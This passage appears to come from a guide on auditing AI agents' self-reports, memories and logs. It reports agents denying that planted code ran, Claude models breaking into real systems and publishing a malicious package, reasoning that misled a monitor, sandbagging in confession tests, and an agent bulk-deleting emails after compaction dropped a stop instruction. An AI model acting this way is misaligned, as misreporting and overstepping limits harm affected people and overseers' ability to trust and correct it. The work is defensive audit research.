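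Across 90 trials with 15 models, the planted code ran in 62. The agent's final report mentioned the problem in only 13 of those 62 trials. In three of the 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. The omissions are easier to excuse than the denials, because the user had asked only for data processing, not a security report. Three false denials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an auditor can't close an incident just because the agent denied it.

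In 46 of the 62 trials, text the agent generated during the run showed some awareness of the risk. An auditor who read everything the agent wrote would have found many more warnings than one who read only the closing report. Inspecting the folder afterwards wouldn't always have helped, because in ten of the trials the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker.

### Anthropic's withdrawn claim about what Claude believed

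A model's written reasoning has misled its developer's own investigators. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's network. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the incident that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

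Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, for mistaken reasons. The model didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic noted these errors but still reported that Claude had believed the registry was part of the exercise. The company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend.

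Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in September, after its researchers had reread the reasoning more thoroughly and compared it with the results of other methods. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

When separate copies of Mythos 5 were given each tool result from the incident without the earlier conversation, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence in isolation, and something in the long transcript changed how it interpreted that evidence. This doesn't show that the model secretly knew the systems were real.

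The researchers also used *resampling*, which meant going back to a chosen point in the transcript, editing the text before it, letting the model continue many times and counting how often each outcome occurred. Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it took the internet for a simulation, doubt about the simulation should have reduced the attacks. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop uploads by the original route, though in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

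Mythos 5's answers about its own actions varied with when and how it was questioned. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It said they might in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it had decided on the upload, but in close to 0% by the time it published the package. When the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted a chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases.

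The evidence from interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal computations, was weaker. One tool turns *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, into descriptions in words. The model's written reasoning called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of those the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own.

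Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The September assessment therefore didn't replace "Claude believed it was a simulation" with "Claude knew it was real". The model's actions are well established but its beliefs remain uncertain, and an outside auditor should report both points in such a case.

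The reasoning could also mislead an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran a monitoring model over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, where an unreleased research model had broken into outside companies' systems, the monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls and results, and would have caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm. An auditor should therefore read the actions with the reasoning hidden, then read the reasoning.

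### When self-reports help

Anthropic trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than resampling or interpretability, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. Resampling results depend on how researchers edit the transcript, and resampling requires access to the same model, which an outside auditor may not have. An auditor needs only the transcript to read the reasoning, and can find in it a decision worth investigating. For example, Mythos 5 at one point wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's defences looked like the real internet, then dismissed the idea one action later.

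Admissions are often more useful than assurances because they tend to be specific. In one proof review on OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the main group it hadn't read. The transcript confirmed that it had opened all 74, and the client knew which proofs still needed to be read. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. When questioned, it listed actions it shouldn't have taken, including a request that had probably deleted a user's account. The company it attacked could check that against its own database.

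But the wording of a question can produce an admission as easily as a denial. Opus 4.7 answered yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. An auditor should start with open questions, ask each one several times, and keep the exact wording with the answers. The text in the model's context also matters. In the Mythos 5 run, the software had twice replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary to save space. After the second replacement, acknowledgements of possible harm rose from near zero to about 40%.

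Whether a model can report on its own internal state at all is a separate research question. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this in Claude models by changing that state directly. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for an ordinary prompt, which gave an activation pattern for the concept of text in capitals. Lindsey then added patterns like this one to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the right strength and in the right part of the network. The experiment needs trials without an injection, because otherwise a model that always answers yes would appear to detect injected thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026),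 a later study of the same ability, the prompt states that half the trials are such controls.

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns intent. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. But the second answer was false, because the model hadn't chosen the word. Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails, and that even when a model correctly detects an injected pattern, it may invent the details it adds. Newer models may do better or worse than the ones in this study.

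OpenAI has tried to make admissions more reliable through training. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe models that first answer a request and then write a *confession*, a separate account of whether the answer followed its instructions. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. They expect models to learn honesty because it is easier than lying. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, a true confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

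One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. Models learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting broken instructions in the answers. But the models' confessions about those answers, scored by the same weak judge, became more accurate and eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy.

A follow-up with a newer version of the training found that when models misbehaved, they admitted more often to breaking an instruction. The results were worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), in which models were told that a score above 50% would prevent their deployment. The models admitted to giving wrong answers but often left out that they had done so to stay below the limit. Such confessions are good evidence of where an auditor should look, but they don't reliably reveal motive. Barak and colleagues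 also found that monitors often did worse with confessions than with written reasoning, though some of those tests were poorly suited to confessions. They warn that a model may confess honestly only about what someone thought to ask.

Training for honesty in one setting may not carry over to another. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier reduced its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. On OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. This is a reason to test confessions on closing reports before relying on them, though it doesn't show that confessions fail, because the earlier training was different from confession training.

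### Using a self-report as a lead

An auditor should use each statement in a self-report to identify a record that should exist if the statement is true, and base the finding on that record. If the record isn't available, the statement can't substitute for it. The same applies to notes that an agent saves for later sessions.

| The agent's statement | What the auditor looks for | If that is missing |
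|---|---|---|
| "All tests passed" | A test run on the delivered version, outside the agent's control | Run the tests again |
| "I read all 221 files" | Tool results with text from each file | The statement is false if the record of tool results is complete, and otherwise undecidable |
| "That file never ran" | Records of commands and file changes from outside the agent's environment | Undecidable, however firm the denial |
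| "I may have deleted an account" | The database's own log and backups | Keep the incident open and tell the database's owner |
| "I thought it was a simulation" | The evidence the agent had received before it acted | Report it only as something the agent wrote |

Auditors should follow up on the system's admissions first, because admissions are specific and evidence may disappear during a delay. But following up on every sentence in the 49 reports that left out the planted Python file would not have uncovered the file. Auditors therefore also have to start from outside records and check whether the report includes what those records show, as they would with a log.

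## Using an AI system's stored memories

An agent writes a closing report in the same run as the work it describes, but if the client in the invoicing example asks in June what the agent did in March, the answer comes from a new run. The model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, normally hold no trace of the March session, because running a model doesn't change them. On the agent service that Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes, each session starts fresh by default, and when it ends, "any state the agent built up is gone". Builders do sometimes train later models on past conversations, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that OpenAI may do so with personal accounts when a setting is on. But such training doesn't provide a dependable way to look up a particular session.

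*AI memory* is text or data that software saves from earlier work and later puts back into the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads two kinds of memory file when a session starts: instructions that users write, and notes that Claude writes from users' corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, Claude treats both as "context, not enforced configuration". An auditor who finds the rule "never email a client without approval" in a memory file therefore knows that the rule was saved, but not whether the agent followed it.

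### From an event to a recollection

Memory products differ, but text typically goes through six steps between sessions. The first is *capture*, when the model or other software selects what to save. ChatGPT's original memory feature mostly saved things when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember", according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, and anything it didn't capture was unavailable later. Capture can also reverse a statement. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a user who has become fascinated by parrots mentions having disliked them before, and the memory system saves "Dislikes parrots".

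*Summarising* shortens the captured text, usually with a model that can drop a condition, merge two events or invent a detail. In *storage*, a new entry may overwrite an old one. OpenAI now has a background process that rewrites ChatGPT's memories to keep them current. For example, once the dates of a planned trip to Singapore have passed, it changes the note to describe the trip as a past event. This helps if the user later asks for a restaurant near home. But if the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the rewrite could replace an accurate note with a false one.

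*Retrieval* searches the stored memories for passages that seem relevant to a new request. It can miss the right entry, return an outdated one, or cut off a passage before an exception it contains. *Insertion* puts the retrieved text into the prompt, sometimes without its date or author. In *generation*, the model writes an answer from everything in the prompt and may fill gaps with plausible details. Users often can't check what the model received. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources below an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

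The table follows one invented message through these steps.

| Stage | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, 12 March | "Don't delete the old rounding rule yet. I'll ask finance on Monday whether invoices from before April still need it." | |
| Stored summary | "Finance to confirm on Monday that the old rounding rule can go. May affect invoices from before April." | The instruction not to delete has gone, and an open question has become an expected yes |
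| Retrieved fragment, 9 June | "Finance to confirm on Monday that the old rounding rule can go." | The warning about earlier invoices has gone |
| Later "recollection" | "Finance confirmed that the old rounding rule could go." | A planned confirmation has become a past event |

An auditor can trace the error by comparing each text with the one before it. The false statement that finance confirmed first appears in generation, since the retrieved fragment still read "to confirm". The more dangerous error happened in summarising, which dropped the instruction not to delete the rule, so the agent may delete it. An auditor who had only the first and last texts could see that the message doesn't support the answer, but couldn't tell the builder which step to fix. None of the four texts shows what finance decided, so the auditor still needs finance's reply.

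### Error rates at each stage

Most tests of memory systems score answers to questions asked at the end, which doesn't show where an error began. HaluMem tests three stages separately: extraction (capture and summarising together), updating and answering. It uses long, generated conversations between an AI assistant and 20 simulated users, with 14,948 facts to remember and 3,467 questions. The conversations also include false suggestions that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. A longer version adds irrelevant conversation until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. A language model, GPT-4o, scored six commercial or open-source memory systems.

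| Stage | Measure | Range across systems, about 160,000 tokens per user | Range across systems, about 1 million tokens per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Facts saved, out of those the system should have saved | 15–74% | 2–82% |
| Extraction | Accuracy of saved memories | 32–62% | 26–46% |
| Extraction | False suggestions that the system ignored | 45–81% | 29–88% |
| Updating | Changed facts updated correctly | 5–62% | 1–65% |
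| Answering | Questions answered correctly | 35–67% | 28–64% |

The extraction figures cover five systems, because the sixth, Zep, offers no way to list what it saved from a session. Systems that ignored most of the false suggestions often did so by saving very little. On the longer histories, Mem0 ignored 88% of them but saved only 3% of the facts it should have saved. MemOS saved 82% of those facts but ignored only 29% of the false suggestions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a stored statement about a user came from the user.

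When updates failed, it was mostly because the system missed them, and about 1% of updates or fewer were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the omissions mainly to failures in extraction, since a system can't update a fact it never saved. So the absence of an event from an agent's memory is very weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, the system with the best overall results. The conversations are also simulated and personal, so the rates don't transfer directly to a coding agent's notes. Newer versions of these systems may do better. The benchmark is most useful to an auditor as a model for testing. A builder can put known facts through its own memory system and compare the saved text with the originals at every stage.

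### How compaction can remove an instruction

An agent can lose information in the same way within a single run. When the history of a long task nears the limit of the context window, the harness asks a model to summarise it, discards the history and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually trigger it when the window is 90–95% full. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary, which then replaces the older turns of the conversation.

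In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing emails this way. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that "it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk while Yue typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

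This is a first-hand account, and the screenshots support what Yue says about the deletions, but the explanation is harder to confirm. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already removed "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files but wasn't sure they were all gone. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop. An auditor would need the history before compaction, the summary, and the text the model received afterwards. That text would show whether the stop messages reached the model. The AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), accordingly attributes the explanation to Yue.

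According to TechBriefly, the agent then admitted violating Yue's instructions and saved a new rule against bulk email operations without explicit approval. If an auditor found that rule in the agent's memory without its date, the rule would appear to have been in force during the deletions.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the incident into an experiment. The researchers gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to", and compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything. The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with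 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept it. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. An auditor who finds an instruction in the summary therefore can't conclude that the agent obeyed it.

*Governance Decay* supports the link between lost rules and violations. Across several models, Chen (2026) found no violations in 90 cases where the rule survived the summary, but violations in 38% of 315 cases where it didn't.

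Studies differ widely on how often compaction drops rules. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long histories, and the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% on average. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of 269 constraints. The 81% figure is probably closer to what a leading coding agent keeps in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and built many of their histories by joining separate conversations.

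But the real sessions lost some kinds of constraint much more often than others. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that models summarise what they need to continue, and an agent can continue without remembering a prohibition. It can also recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but a rule the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

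In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely returns. The loss varied by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51. Yet the scores of the two models with the largest context windows barely changed whether the harness compacted their histories into summaries earlier or later. A client therefore can't tell from working software whether the agent still had its instructions. An auditor also shouldn't blame compaction for every breach, because in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

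Builders can protect rules by keeping them outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints from each user message into a list, which software appended to the compacted history. The list retained more than 90% of the constraints, and compliance on two-choice test questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The list would also give an auditor a readable record of which rules were still in the agent's context.

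The summary may not be readable. OpenAI offers developers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so an auditor can't check what it kept. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that saved the whole history to a file before each compaction. This didn't improve the agents' scores, but an auditor could use the file to recover the lost instructions. A buyer who expects to audit an agent should ask for such a file in the contract. The file is still the harness's own record, though, and may have the gaps that Dai and colleagues found.

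### Planted memories and version histories

False memories can also come from outsiders. Someone can put a false statement in a web page, email or shared file, and an agent that reads it may save it as fact. The false memory can then affect sessions that never open the original source. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before it loads certain outside files into memory, because other people can add files to a shared project. i-SCOOP, a technology site, recommends read-only memory for agents that process untrusted input. An auditor who finds a suspicious memory should check what the agent read just before saving it.

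A version history makes that search easier. Letta's *MemFS* stores an agent's memory as text files in Git, the version control system most programmers use, and saves every edit as a new version. Anthropic's service also creates a version for every change and records which session made each of an agent's writes. If nobody has altered the history, an auditor can see what the memory contained on a given date, in what order entries appeared, and which session added a false one. In the rounding example, the history would show that the first saved note already lacked the instruction not to delete the rule, so the instruction was lost before the note was stored.

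The history would not show what finance decided. It would preserve false notes as well as true ones, and an edit labelled "corrected" might have replaced a true note with a false one. A detailed history can make a memory look more reliable than it is, since the same agent may have written every entry.

A saved note may also never have reached the model. Letta loads some files on every turn and others only when they seem relevant. *Memorix* (2026) points out that the history of individual files doesn't show which files an agent was meant to read together. The auditor therefore needs a record of what the harness inserted into the prompt. Anthropic's service would help here because it lists the agent's reads of its memory files among the session's tool calls.

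Version histories can also have gaps. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, although it keeps the recent versions of memories still in use. Customers can also remove the content of an old version but keep the record of who changed it and when. This is a sensible way to erase a leaked password, but the auditor should ask why somebody removed the text. An auditor checking in June what an agent remembered in March may find that those versions have been deleted, so the builder should export versions within 30 days.

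Better records don't necessarily make an agent more accurate. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) compared memory kept in Git with other kinds of storage and found equal accuracy. An apparent gain of 15 percentage points on 40 problems disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under a preregistered plan. Git did make it possible to compare versions, trace where they came from and replay the work, all of which an auditor needs to do.

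The original conversation is still better evidence than any version of a note about it. Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, writes that the reasoning behind code changes often sits in transcripts that vanish with the session. Guo makes a Git-based memory tool, but still names capturing that reasoning as the remaining constraint. *Lore* (2026) contrasts its own approach, which saves constraints and rejected alternatives distilled from a conversation, with the git-ai project, which links AI-written code to the full transcript. The distilled notes give the next agent less to read, but an auditor should prefer the transcript because the notes can be checked against it.

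### Asking a later model about earlier work

By June the builder may have replaced the model that did the work in March. If the client asks the new model why it kept the old rounding rule, the model may answer "I kept it because finance hadn't replied", although it made no such decision. It has only the saved notes, the code and any part of the old transcript that the harness supplies. Lindsey's experiments suggested that a model's answer about its own output can depend partly on its internal state earlier in the same conversation. The new model can't use even that unreliable source, because it doesn't have its predecessor's internal state.

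When a model starts a new session with only a summary of an earlier one, its first-person account of the earlier session is an interpretation of documents. Another model or a person could interpret the same documents just as well. The auditor should ask which file and passage support the account, then trace that passage back to the original message or tool result. If no passage supports the account, the auditor should treat it as a guess.

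## Comparing an agent's log with a record kept by someone else

Tracing an agent's account back to a logged tool result proves little if the log misstates the result. Dai and colleagues describe a log written only by the harness as hearsay, because no other source confirms what happened. Zhao's proof implies that more careful reading can't make up for a missing independent record. The auditor needs a *second writer*, a party or component that keeps an independent record of the same events.

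### What sixteen frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept a log intended for audits, but a reader still had to trust the framework. Fourteen of the sixteen either kept no durable record of a session or rewrote or deleted that record in normal operation.

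Language models did most of this audit. Claude Sonnet 5 scored every framework three times on each property and had to cite a file and line for each score. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated the scoring and also found no checkable record. Human annotators reviewed other parts of the audit but not this finding. They agreed with Claude on 26 of 33 scores, just below the researchers' minimum of 80%. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

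Commercial tracing platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse don't solve the problem. They collect an agent's prompts and tool calls for debugging, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that they assume a cooperative operator. They also depend on what the agent's software passes to them. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that if an agent writes and runs a script, the script's actions may be missing from the trace. A harness log and a trace from such a platform may therefore come from the same source, in which case an auditor can't use one as an independent check on the other.

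### How well readers notice a false record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can spot a false record. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, which produced 140 records. A script then made altered copies of 115 of them by removing, rewriting or adding an entry. Three language models and twenty people judged altered and unaltered copies one at a time. Three people judged each copy, and the human figures are their majority verdicts.

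| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged about four in ten honest records. If one record in ten were false, roughly four in five of Gemini's flags would be false alarms, as would about half of Claude's. People noticed 19 of 41 added entries but only 7 of 28 rewritten ones. A careful forger would probably be harder to catch than the script, which often changed a test's verdict but left the error messages around it in place.

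Readers also judged the 28 aider records described earlier, which the harness falsified as it wrote them and which still passed its own hash-chain check. In 14 of them, the harness had added a passage stating that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and that every test passed. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted this passage as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When asked whether the record was faithful, Claude flagged all 14. But it also flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, so its answers were almost useless for detecting omissions.

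The models were better at finding bugs than at judging their own evidence. They identified the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs when working from the harness's record. They also had to cite supporting passages and label each as corroborated or as only the agent's narration. The researchers labelled the same passages with a mechanical rule based on who wrote them. The rule counts a tool result as corroboration and the agent's message "All checks pass" as narration.

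Claude labeled 87% of its citations as corroborated, while the rule counted 69%. The gap was much larger for Gemini (96% and 41%) and DeepSeek (94% and 48%). Even the rule was lenient, because it accepted tool results that the harness had recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to material that the harness hadn't written. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore have a program, not the model, label who wrote each cited passage.

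### Logging at two points outside the harness

Every harness has to exchange text with a model and act on an environment, for instance by running programs and changing files. Dai and colleagues tested a remedy that puts a logger at each of these points.

1. All traffic to the model passes through a *proxy*, a relay program that logs every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
2. A monitor of the environment logs each program that starts and each file that changes. It also logs *exit codes*, the numbers that programs return when they end. Zero normally means success.
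3. Both loggers write to a *ledger* outside the harness. They have permission to add rows but not to change or delete them. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. Another small program copies the harness's own log while the harness is writing it, which exposes any later edits.
5. After the run, a script splits the harness's log into units, such as one model message or one tool result, and compares them with the ledger in both directions.

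The auditor first looks for each unit of the ledger in the harness's log, and anything missing there is an omission. The auditor then looks for each unit of the log in the ledger, which exposes additions. Financial auditors also trace in both directions to catch both kinds of error. A rewritten entry can fail both comparisons, because the original wording is missing from the log and the new wording is missing from the ledger.

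Some differences are harmless, such as when a harness adds its own notice that it never sends to the model, so the script needs a short list of exemptions. The researchers defined these by an entry's position and structure rather than its wording, since a forger could copy the wording.

*AgentSight* (2025) monitored agents from outside before Dai and colleagues did. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel, to observe an agent's encrypted model traffic and its system calls. Dai and colleagues added the two-way comparison with the harness's own log and measured how often it works.

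The method also requires that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In one set of 84 runs, the researchers enforced this by putting the harness on a closed network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded.

### A worked reconciliation

Suppose the client in the invoicing example had required the agent to work on a computer the client controlled, with both loggers running, and the builder's harness had written its log as usual. These six lines are invented.

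| Line | Harness's log | Client's ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:55, model asks to open the rounding code | The same request in a model reply | Match |
| 2 | 13:58, model asks to edit the rounding code | The same request in a model reply; the file changed | Match |
| 3 | No entry | 14:01, model asks to edit a rounding test; the file changed | Omission |
| 4 | 14:02, test result "212 passed" | The same text in a request to the model; the test program returned 0 | Match |
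| 5 | 14:03, model message "I reran all tests on a clean copy and they passed" | No such reply, and no test program started after 14:02 | Addition |
| 6 | 14:04, harness notice "Session closed" | No entry | Exempt |

Line 3 may explain why the client's test server found a failure at 14:20. It shows that the agent edited a test one minute before the run on line 4, while the server used its own copy of the tests. All tests did pass in the agent's run, but the edit may have weakened one of them. The auditor should compare the two versions of that test and check whether it is the one that failed on the server.

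The ledger doesn't show why the harness left out the edit. The file changed, so the request was apparently carried out. The harness therefore probably didn't reject the request and fail to save it, as SWE-agent sometimes does. A logging fault is still a possible innocent explanation.

Line 5 is more serious, because all the model's replies passed through the proxy and its sentence wasn't among them. The harness, or somebody with access to its log, must have added the sentence. If the model had written it, line 5 would have matched the model side of the ledger, which establishes only what the model wrote. The auditor would then have needed the environment side, which has no second test run, to show that the sentence was false.

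### Results on unfamiliar records

One test used 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model for which Dai and colleagues had not written the comparison rules. The two comparisons caught 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 additions.

With only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, the search for additions falsely flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. Adding more exemptions left only one false alarm, but the researchers had read the records by then, so this figure is a poor guide to how the method would do on new ones.

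The researchers therefore fixed all the rules and exemptions before starting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparisons caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for additions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, all because of a real fault in SWE-agent. Rules that never flag anything would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledgers of different runs. The search for additions flagged all 199.

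Those 84 runs covered three harnesses. The researchers later tested the other two, cline and opencode, under the same rules. They caught 52 of 56 alterations and wrongly reported no additions in 56 unaltered records. Five of the 52 depend on a correction made after the results were in, because the original scoring script couldn't read opencode's database export properly. The search for omissions also flagged six unaltered cline records, in which the harness had stored shortened versions of long files.

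The method was less reliable against an attacker who knew the rules. A model with access to the rules and the ledger tried to add 100 false entries, in two rounds of 50. The original rules caught 65 of them. After the first round, the researchers repaired one line of code. The repaired version caught all 50 entries in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records that the original rules had passed.

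The method needs few resources to run. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the copying program kept every version. The proxy typically delayed each call to the model by about a millisecond.

### The calls missing from SWE-agent's records

As described earlier, SWE-agent rejects some tool calls and leaves them out of its record, a fault that nobody had planted. In its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 (9%) were missing from the record. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls at once, and 14 included a time limit, an argument that SWE-agent rejects. Dai and colleagues couldn't explain the other two.

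The rejection messages reached the model but not the record, so the model's next steps may have been a response to text that a reader can't see. The rejected calls never ran, so the gap matters little for a claim about what the agent changed. But an auditor couldn't use these records to support a claim that the agent never tried to do something, such as delete customer data.

The fault appeared more often with some models than with others. The researchers classed 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records as misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. Four more GPT-5.5 records lacked a call but fell below the comparison's thresholds. A builder that tests its logging with one model can introduce a gap by switching to another, even without changing the harness, so the comparison needs repeating after each switch.

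### What the ledger can miss

A harness could give the model the same false information it writes in its log. The false text would then enter the ledger through the proxy, and the log and ledger would agree. Dai and colleagues tested this with a harness that reported failed tests as passed. The exit code on the environment side exposed the false result in all 11 runs where this happened, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

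Giving a reader the ledger did not replace this mechanical check. In two of the runs, the bug was still there at the end. Claude correctly reported this from the harness's record alone, but wrongly reported both bugs as fixed when it was also given the ledger. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but in the larger tests, too, the ledger barely changed how often readers named the right fault.

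An exit code doesn't contain a program's output, so if the harness alters the last tool result of a run, which never returns to the model, the ledger can show at most that the program failed. The search for additions also doesn't cover prompts that the harness writes, because no second writer records where they came from.

Actions that bypass both loggers do not appear in the ledger. The researchers could close the network because their tasks worked without internet access, but an agent that books flights or sends email needs other outside connections, each with its own logger. All the tasks were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so the error rates may not hold for an agent that does other work or runs for days.

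An operator who controls both the harness's log and the ledger can rewrite both. According to the manual for *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, its ledger has no outside anchor yet, so it proves "internal consistency, not independent witness".

Logging actions before they run has the same limit. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta in which separate components propose, approve and carry out each action, and each can write only certain kinds of log entry. The component that carries out an action waits for an approval in the log, which makes unlogged actions less likely. But if the operator runs all the components and stores the log, an outsider still has to rely on the operator's account.

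### Copies held by the model provider

The company that runs the model can also keep a separate record for comparison. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues retrieved that company's stored copies of all 708 model calls. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparisons gave the same findings with either source. An operator who had rewritten the ledger could not have changed these copies to match.

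An auditor can't assume that such copies exist. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, the service returns only calls that the customer made with the "store" setting on. Customers can also delete stored calls, according to the documentation for a Perl library on MetaCPAN. Even the researchers retrieved only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316.

OpenAI separately keeps abuse-monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts and replies. An auditor shouldn't count on getting these logs, because they exist to enforce the company's policies. The contract should require the builder to turn storage on and leave the stored copies in place, and the auditor should collect those copies directly from the provider soon after each run.

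The provider's copy covers only model traffic, so it can't replace the record of programs and files. It also isn't independent when the provider is the party under audit, as OpenAI was in a case of altered transcripts discussed later.

### Choosing a second writer in an ordinary firm

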